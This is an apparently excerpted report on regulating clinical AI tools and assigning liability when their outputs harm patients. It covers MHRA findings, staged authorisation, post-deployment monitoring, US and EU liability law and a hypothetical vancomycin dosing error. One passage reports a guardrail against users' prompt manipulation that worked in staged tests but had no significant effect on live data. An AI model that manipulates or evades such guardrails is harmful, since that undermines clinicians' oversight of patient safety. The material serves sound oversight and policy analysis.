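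Under MHRA's July guidance, unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so a tool with this record could still be outside device law. MHRA expects manufacturers to design their products to stay within scope, but if a tool isn't a device, the hospital is mainly responsible for checking that they have.

TORTUS tested two safety mechanisms. One removed fabricated content and worked consistently, both in virtual tests and when run in the background on live data. The other, a runtime guardrail against prompt manipulation by users, greatly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the tool. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore probably came mostly from something other than that guardrail. Hospitals therefore have good reason to ask whether a supplier tested its controls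 on ordinary work or only on staged attacks.

The tool's precision in real use was 0.989, or about 1.1 errors per 100 items. If an item is a single statement and errors are independent, a note with 30 statements would have a 28% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.989³⁰). Precision also doesn't count omissions. Some of the Airlock's experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians pointed out that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy in their own notes either. The experts preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors.

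MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) states that the companies ran all the tests and analyses themselves, so the favourable figures call for some caution. The 39% and 20% figures are more credible than most company results because they don't make the product look good.

The Airlock also concluded that human oversight changes over a product's life. When a tool is usually right, people tend to check it less, so a safety case that was sound at launch may be weaker a year later. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. Both measures are easy to collect, but neither shows whether the doctor caught the dangerous errors, so a hospital should also plant a few known errors to test this.

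Several small additions changed how workshop participants saw another product, an AI weight-loss service from the company Numan. Longer memory, personal advice for a condition and clinician-reviewed test results each seemed low-risk, but together they made the service seem like a medical device instead of a wellness product. Manufacturers and hospitals should therefore review the whole product periodically, because checking each new feature alone could miss such a change.

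### What the national commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) to advise on future rules, and the commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They aren't law, and the government has not yet responded.

The independent Commission led by NHS doctors mainly concludes that a single approval before sale suits language models badly, because they can behave differently in different settings and change after release. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants staged authorisation, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight guardrails, then gain fuller authorisation as evidence from real use built up. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use.

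This resembles the exchange of testing for monitoring that the FDA has discussed. In both, a small supervised trial can miss a rare, severe error. However, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under the Commission's proposal, manufacturers would work in the early stage with healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready, with extra risk controls in place.

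The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's controls, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance, and the MHRA could fine those that break the law. Some software that manufacturers now declare to be Class I themselves might need outside review first.

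These are sensible proposals, but they depend on hospitals having staff to do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, called the NHS's capacity and skills "the real test". HSSIB, England's safety investigator, has begun investigating voice-recording tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The investigation could provide evidence about incidents that companies' own tests don't.

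### Who must act when performance falls?

Suppose a hospital's monthly audit finds that wrong dosing intervals have risen from 1% of drafts to 3% since a model update. Doctors have caught every error, so no patient has been harmed. The table shows who would have to respond.

| Product and party | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant (a device): manufacturer | Investigate and correct the fault under device law, and under the AI Act from August 2028 | Investigate and correct the fault under device law |
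| Dosing assistant: hospital | From August 2028, tell the provider and the authority and suspend use if the system presents a risk | Manage the risk under DCB0160; guidance encourages it to report concerns |
| Note-writing tool (not a device): supplier | Mostly what the contract requires | Review the hazard under DCB0129, plus what the contract requires |
| Note-writing tool: hospital | Its general duties to patients under national law | Manage the risk under DCB0160 |

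The EU will have the clearer rule on when a hospital must stop using the dosing assistant. Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present an unacceptable risk to health, even if no one has been injured. The provider then has to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that no longer complies. In England, the hospital's decision to stop depends more on its own safety case and its clinical safety officer.

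England handles note-writing tools, which are far more common, better than the EU does. Its standards apply to them even though device law doesn't, so the supplier and the hospital each have a named clinician and a hazard log to update. In the EU, a hospital that wants its supplier to do this has to negotiate it.

Neither the EU nor the UK sets the error rate at which someone must act. With 100 drafts a month and a true error rate of 1%, an audit would find three or more errors about one month in 12 by chance. A manager who saw three errors could reasonably wait for another month's figures, but if the error rate had really tripled, patients would remain exposed in the meantime. The MHRA notes that a statistically significant change may not matter to patients, and that a change can matter to them before the statistics are clear. It also found that current monitoring rules assume distinct,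 detectable failures and are poorly suited to gradual change.

The manufacturer can settle the question sooner by combining audits from several hospitals, if the hospitals report weak signals as well as confirmed faults. The hospital can require this in its contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, tells boards to secure rights to monitor performance and address problems, including when the supplier updates the AI model. For the dosing assistant, the contract could require the supplier to investigate within a day if an audit finds three wrong intervals in 100 drafts, and let the hospital return to the previous version in the meantime.

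## Who answers when a checked output harms a patient?

Regulators can make a manufacturer correct or withdraw a product, but they seldom compensate the patient. If the man with a clearance of 35 ml/min received vancomycin every 8 hours and his kidneys failed, he would normally have to bring a legal claim against one or more of the parties behind the order. Few countries have written rules on who is responsible when an AI system makes an error. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of Europe from November 2025, in which only four countries had such standards. In countries without them, lawyers have to apply older law.

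### Negligence by the clinician or the hospital

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and injured him as a result. To decide whether a doctor fell short, courts compare her with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. Checking kidney function before choosing a vancomycin dosing interval is routine, so a doctor who skipped it would have trouble defending the order, whether she wrote it herself or signed a model's draft.

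It is less clear how carefully a competent doctor has to read AI text in general. KevinMD's opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that the standard of care for a psychiatrist increasingly includes how she oversees AI. But if most doctors miss a certain kind of error in a draft, as in Biro's simulation, a defence expert could plausibly testify that a competent doctor might miss it too.

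A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many doctors in US hospitals are not employees. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as buying a tool without testing it, ignoring reports of errors or failing to train staff.

Some US courts and many legal scholars describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a loose barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

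B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital could check every vancomycin interval against the chart for $30,000 a year. Its assistant writes 50 wrong intervals a year, one in five of those that reach a patient causes kidney damage, and each injury costs $40,000 (all invented figures). If doctors catch a third of the errors, about 33 reach patients and the expected harm is about $267,000, so the hospital should have bought the check. If doctors catch 95%, the expected harm is $20,000 and the decision is defensible.

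The hospital's legal position therefore depends partly on how well its doctors review drafts. A hospital that has never measured this can't easily show that relying on their review was reasonable.

### Product liability in the United States

A patient can also sue the maker of a defective product. US law recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in a particular item, an unsafe design, and inadequate warnings or instructions. For the vancomycin assistant, the design claim would probably be the strongest. In many states the patient has to show that a safer design was practical, and he could point out that software can compare a dose with a creatinine result.

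The maker has several possible defenses. One is that software is not a product, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat it as one, though this is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

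Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A vendor might argue that a clear notice to check every dose meets its own duty to warn. That would help against a claim about warnings, but less against a claim that the design was unsafe.

Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding form of approval. A vendor that keeps its note-writing tool outside device law avoids the FDA's requirements but doesn't get this protection, which leaves it more exposed to lawsuits.

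Very few court decisions concern AI in medicine. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's 2024 review of US case law in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also covered disputes over ordinary software. The lack of cases is poor evidence that the tools are safe. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from NSO, an insurance programme for nurses, lists the severity of the injury, the difficulty of proving negligence and the case's appeal to a lawyer among the factors in liability risk. US injury lawyers usually take a share of the damages, so a patient who recovers after two days of excess vancomycin may not find one to represent him.

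### A ruling for the developer in Alabama

One of the US rulings closest to this question came from Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, in a case over a patient's death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

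The Alabama decision is useful to vendors, since many have similar terms, but it comes from one state and concerns a screening tool. A language model that drafts a complete order arguably does more of the doctor's work than a screening result. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that US courts are coming to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave, whether the companies designed, trained or deployed them. If he is right, the Alabama result may not be typical.

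### How contracts move the cost

An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to a contract to cover another's legal losses, and it can protect either side. The patient never signed the contract, so he can normally still sue whoever injured him. The clause then determines who pays in the end.

Suppose a court awards him $500,000 and finds the vendor 60% responsible and the hospital 40%.

| Contract | Vendor's final cost | Hospital's final cost |
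|---|---|---|
| No indemnification | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies vendor for all claims from clinical use | $0 | $500,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies hospital, up to one year's fees of $80,000 | $380,000 | $120,000 |

In the second row, the vendor was mostly to blame but pays nothing. In the third row, the hospital has an indemnity that covers less than half of its share, so the cap on an indemnity can matter as much as the indemnity itself.

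NSO's slides describe a buyer's market and advise healthcare organisations to negotiate for indemnification, adequate developer insurance, information that supports monitoring, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. The insurance is important because a small vendor's indemnity is worth little if the company has no money. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that vendors may resist broad indemnities and recommends that the indemnity clause expressly cover claims about algorithmic bias.

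A large hospital group can negotiate a vendor's terms, but a doctor with her own practice often has to accept the standard ones. An article on KevinMD describes terms that put all the risk from the model's mistakes on the clinician, and argues that disclaiming all liability was acceptable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. A doctor offered such terms should ask her insurer whether she would be covered, because malpractice policies often exclude liability that a doctor has taken on by contract.

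### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change this division. It published its views on who should be responsible when clinical AI fails on 29 October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. Its main argument, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), is that physicians shouldn't have to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

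Eleven days later the AMA's House of Delegates went further. Under its policy of 9 November, the AMA will seek state and federal laws with these effects:

- Physicians would have protection when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. For a defective product, liability would rest with the vendor, manufacturer or distributor.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product.
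- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.
- Physicians would have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

An earlier AMA policy already assigned "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*. The policy also said that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses.

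The proposal is strongest where the doctor has no practical way to find the error. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, whose inputs the doctor may be unable to verify. The proposal is weaker for the vancomycin order, because the doctor can open the creatinine result in the chart.

The protection would depend on how courts read "as intended". Most vendors intend a doctor to review each draft before she signs it. If a court decided that a doctor who missed an error had not reviewed the draft properly, she would lose the protection when she needed it. But if signing alone counted as intended use, she would have less reason to check the draft. A law would need to define a reasonable review, perhaps by what doctors can catch in the time their employers allow.

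If a state protected doctors from liability while its courts still accepted a licence like the one in Alabama as a defence, a seriously injured patient could have nobody to pay for the harm. The AMA's demand that vendors accept liability and carry insurance is therefore essential to its plan, because a legislature that passed only the protection for doctors would make patients worse off. The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients, but it also represents the doctors who would gain from the liability protection.

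Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. One of California's new laws requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. US courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a rule like this could support a claim by a patient whose doctor was under pressure to accept AI drafts. KFF adds that some Democrats in the incoming Congress plan legislation to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI output.

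### The accountability vacuum

Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, published in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, that current arrangements can leave nobody clearly responsible, which they call an "accountability vacuum". They imagine a patient who follows a chatbot's triage advice and is harmed after a late diagnosis. The clinician didn't write the advice, the institution had approved the tool for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability, so each has a plausible defence.

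They accept that the problem is older than language models, and cite research on how the nearest human operator tends to get the blame when a wider system fails. This complicates the idea of a responsibility vacuum. In many countries an injured patient can sue the doctor, though the doctor could often have done little to prevent the error. The case of a patient who used a chatbot without seeing a doctor is closer to a true vacuum.

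Mourão and Juliasse propose that an institution should let a language model influence care only after it meets three conditions, which they call "earned delegation":

1. The evidence is proportionate to the clinical risk and comes from the setting where staff will use the model.
2. Clinicians have the time, authority and support to question the output and reject it.
3. The vendor, the institution and the clinical service have agreed who is responsible for each foreseeable failure.

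A tool must meet every condition, so one with excellent test results but no one named as responsible for its failures would not qualify. The first condition alone would rule out many tools. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review that found 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

The hospital would record all this in a charter before switching the tool on. In the example of a triage chatbot, the vendor's clinical safety officer answers for the model's performance and for giving notice of updates. The deputy medical director answers for the approved use and the design of the oversight, and the head of emergency services answers for overrides and incident reports. The named clinical lead must suspend the chatbot within one working day if two consecutive monthly reviews find that it underestimates urgency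 too often, or if it does so in a single serious event.

A charter like this would help after an injury because it would show what each party had agreed to do. A hospital with a charter for the vancomycin assistant could look up who was responsible for checking doses against kidney function. But a charter doesn't replace the law or the contract. If the charter makes the vendor responsible for wrong doses and the licence disclaims all liability for them, the hospital and vendor will argue over which document counts, so the hospital should put the same terms in both. The vancomycin example is hypothetical, and no institution has yet tested the framework prospectively.

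Two weeks before releasing its liability framework, the AMA published a similar principle for AI agents, which Kallur quotes as "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

### The case for placing responsibility with those who configure and use the tool

Developers have serious arguments for sharing liability with hospitals and doctors. A foundation-model company never sees the patient and usually doesn't know that its model is writing vancomycin orders. The hospital decides which results the software sends, which checks are on and who may approve an order, and the doctor can examine the patient. If liability is meant to prevent harm, some of the cost should fall on those closest to the decision.

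A general model also has a very wide range of uses. If its developer had to insure against every injury from products that other companies build on it, the developer would either charge everyone more or prohibit medical use, and hospitals would lose some tools that help patients. A hospital would also have less reason to test a tool or keep its own rules up to date if it knew the developer would pay for any harm.

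These arguments hold up well for errors caused by a hospital's settings, but are much weaker for faults in the model or product that the hospital can't see. Hilbert's paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* addresses the claim that nobody can predict what a model will write. As The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises it, being unable to predict every output doesn't remove responsibility for known kinds of failure. Fabricated or unsuitable doses are a known kind of failure, so a vendor selling a dosing assistant can't reasonably call one a surprise.

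Hilbert traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the objective set for the system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after deployment. This is a sensible order for an investigation, which could find several parties at fault. The approach is a proposal rather than law, and it doesn't set the percentage of fault a court should assign to each party.

### Suits over consumer chatbots

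The 2026 suits against OpenAI over health advice concern ChatGPT as a consumer product. The plaintiffs allege that its answers contributed to harm, but they still have to prove what the chatbot wrote, that its design or warnings were inadequate, and that this caused the injury.

The cases are a limited guide to hospital tools because they involve no hospital to share the blame and no doctor whose signature might serve as a defence. OpenAI trained the model, designed the product and ran its filters, so the main question is how to divide responsibility between the company and the user.

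Mourão and Juliasse cite an experiment in which language models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of 1,800 tests. When members of the public used the same models, they identified a correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses, no better than people who used whatever resources they liked. A chatbot company could argue that users leave out symptoms or misread good answers. A plaintiff could reply that the company knows how ordinary people use its product and should design and test it for them. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger if the company promotes the product for health questions.

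Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for information supplied by someone else. It may not cover chatbots, because they write new text. Companies may also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. Plaintiffs may avoid some of these problems by claiming that the design was unsafe, for example because the app failed to direct a user in danger to a helpline. If higher courts accept such claims, patients injured by hospital software could use the same reasoning.

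### The EU Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled some questions that US courts are still deciding. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI software that runs on the vendor's own computers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

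Liability under the directive is strict. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Several provisions would matter to the man in the vancomycin case:

- If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the prompt and the chart extract. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
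- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and he shows that it is likely.
- The vendor's liability to him doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the doctor, also contributed to the harm. The vendor may be able to recover some of the money from her or the hospital under national law.
- A contract can't exclude or limit the vendor's liability to him.
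- The maker of a defective component can be liable too. A foundation model inside a clinical product could be such a component.

A vendor is also liable if a later update under its control introduced the defect, even if the product was safe on the day of sale. This would matter if a new model version started writing "every 8 hours". The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such a model into a product it sells is still responsible for the whole product.

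The directive doesn't cover negligent medical care. A claim against the doctor, or against the hospital for poor supervision, still depends on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private vendor, because EU directives don't directly create duties between private parties. States can also choose whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The same injury may therefore lead to different results in different countries.

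The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. Patients there would rely on negligence law or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is uncertain whether that Act covers software supplied online.

### The vancomycin error in five set-ups

Assume the man received the 8-hour doses for two days and has lasting kidney damage. In every version he also has to prove that the vancomycin caused the damage. His kidneys were already weak and he had a serious infection, so the defendants would probably blame those. High measured levels of vancomycin in his blood would help his case.

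None of the rulings above involved a language model that wrote a clinical order, so the "likely to be liable" column is a judgment about how existing law would apply.

| Set-up | Who could have prevented the harm | Who has the evidence | Likely to be liable | Untested in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model unchanged | Vendor, with a check against the chart; doctor, by opening the result | Vendor has the input, prompt and model version; hospital has the signed order and blood levels | Doctor and usually her employer; in the EU, the vendor too if the product was defective | Whether a wrong generated dose is a product defect in the US |
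| Hospital turned a filter off | Hospital; doctor | Hospital has the record of the change; vendor knows what the filter would have caught | Hospital, and probably the doctor | How far a vendor answers for allowing customers to turn it off |
| Hospital wrote the dose rule wrongly | Hospital's owner of the rule; doctor | Hospital has nearly all of it | Hospital, and possibly the doctor | Little, because a wrong written protocol raises similar questions |
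| Hospital fine-tuned the model | Hospital, by testing the new version; doctor | Hospital has the training data and tests; vendor or developer has the original model | Hospital, and possibly the doctor | How to prove that fine-tuning caused one particular error |
| Clinician overrode a warning | Doctor | Hospital or vendor has the alert log | Doctor and usually her employer | Whether too many false alarms shift blame to the hospital or vendor |

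If the vendor's model was unchanged, the patient's lawyer would probably start with the doctor, because her failure to check the creatinine is the easiest to prove. She could answer that the vendor knew doctors miss such errors and could have displayed the clearance beside the dose. That could support a claim against the vendor for unsafe design, though it may not excuse her. The foundation model's developer would be a less likely target in the US unless it knew of a specific fault and failed to tell the vendor. If the software had sent the model last month's creatinine, the hospital and vendor would also have to establish who built that connection.

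**The hospital turned a filter off.** The patient would have to show that the filter would have caught this order. A check of dosing intervals against clearance would have caught it, but a guard model for dangerous requests would have let it through, so switching off the guard model wouldn't have caused the injury. The hospital might still have had a good reason for switching off a useful filter, for example if it blocked so many correct orders that it delayed treatment. The hospital would need a record of who made the decision, what test results they saw and what replaced the filter. A vendor that had warned against switching the filter off would have a strong defence. In the EU, the hospital might count as a manufacturer if the change was a substantial modification outside the vendor's control. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar test.

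**The hospital wrote the dose rule wrongly.** Suppose the rule should allow 8-hour dosing only above a clearance of 100, but a pharmacist typed 30. The software applied the rule as typed and approved the order for a man with a clearance of 35. This is the clearest case against the hospital. The doctor has a better defence than in the first version because her hospital's rule approved the interval, but a court could still expect her to notice such an unusual dose. The vendor would probably not be liable unless it had supplied the wrong figure or promised to check the hospital's entries.

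**Hospital fine-tuned the model.** The original model may also have written "8" occasionally, so the patient has to connect his order to the hospital's change. Engineers could send the same input to both versions thousands of times and compare the error rates. If the original model makes the error at rate r₀ and the fine-tuned one at a higher rate r₁, the probability that fine-tuning was responsible for a given error is roughly

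(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

A rise in risk from 1% to 3% gives a 67% probability of causation, which is above the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases, while a rise from 1% to 1.5% gives only 33%. Courts have used similar reasoning about doubled risks in toxic substance cases, but they haven't always accepted it, and its use for a language model is untested. The comparison also needs the logged input and working copies of both versions, so a hospital that deleted the original model would have destroyed evidence that might have helped it.

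An EU court could well treat the hospital as the manufacturer of the modified product. The patient might then need to prove only that the product was defective and caused his injury, not that anyone was careless.

If a doctor clicked past a warning such as "clearance 35: interval too short", the vendor and the hospital both have a strong defence. Her reason matters, though, because she might have known that the laboratory was about to correct the result. The framework in *AI liability* therefore has clinicians record a brief reason for each override. If she gave no reason and the log shows that she dismissed the warning in one second, her defence is weak.

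She could respond that nearly all the previous warnings were false and that the hospital knew it. The alert log would show whether she was right. A hospital that saw doctors override 98% of warnings and changed nothing would struggle to argue that the warning was a serious safeguard.

The AMA's November policy might help her because it would protect a doctor who declines an AI tool's recommendation, and a guard model's warning is arguably a recommendation to change the order. Read literally, the policy could cover a doctor who ignored a correct warning as well as one who rejected bad advice. Legislators who adopt it would have to limit the protection to doctors who had a reasonable basis for disagreeing.
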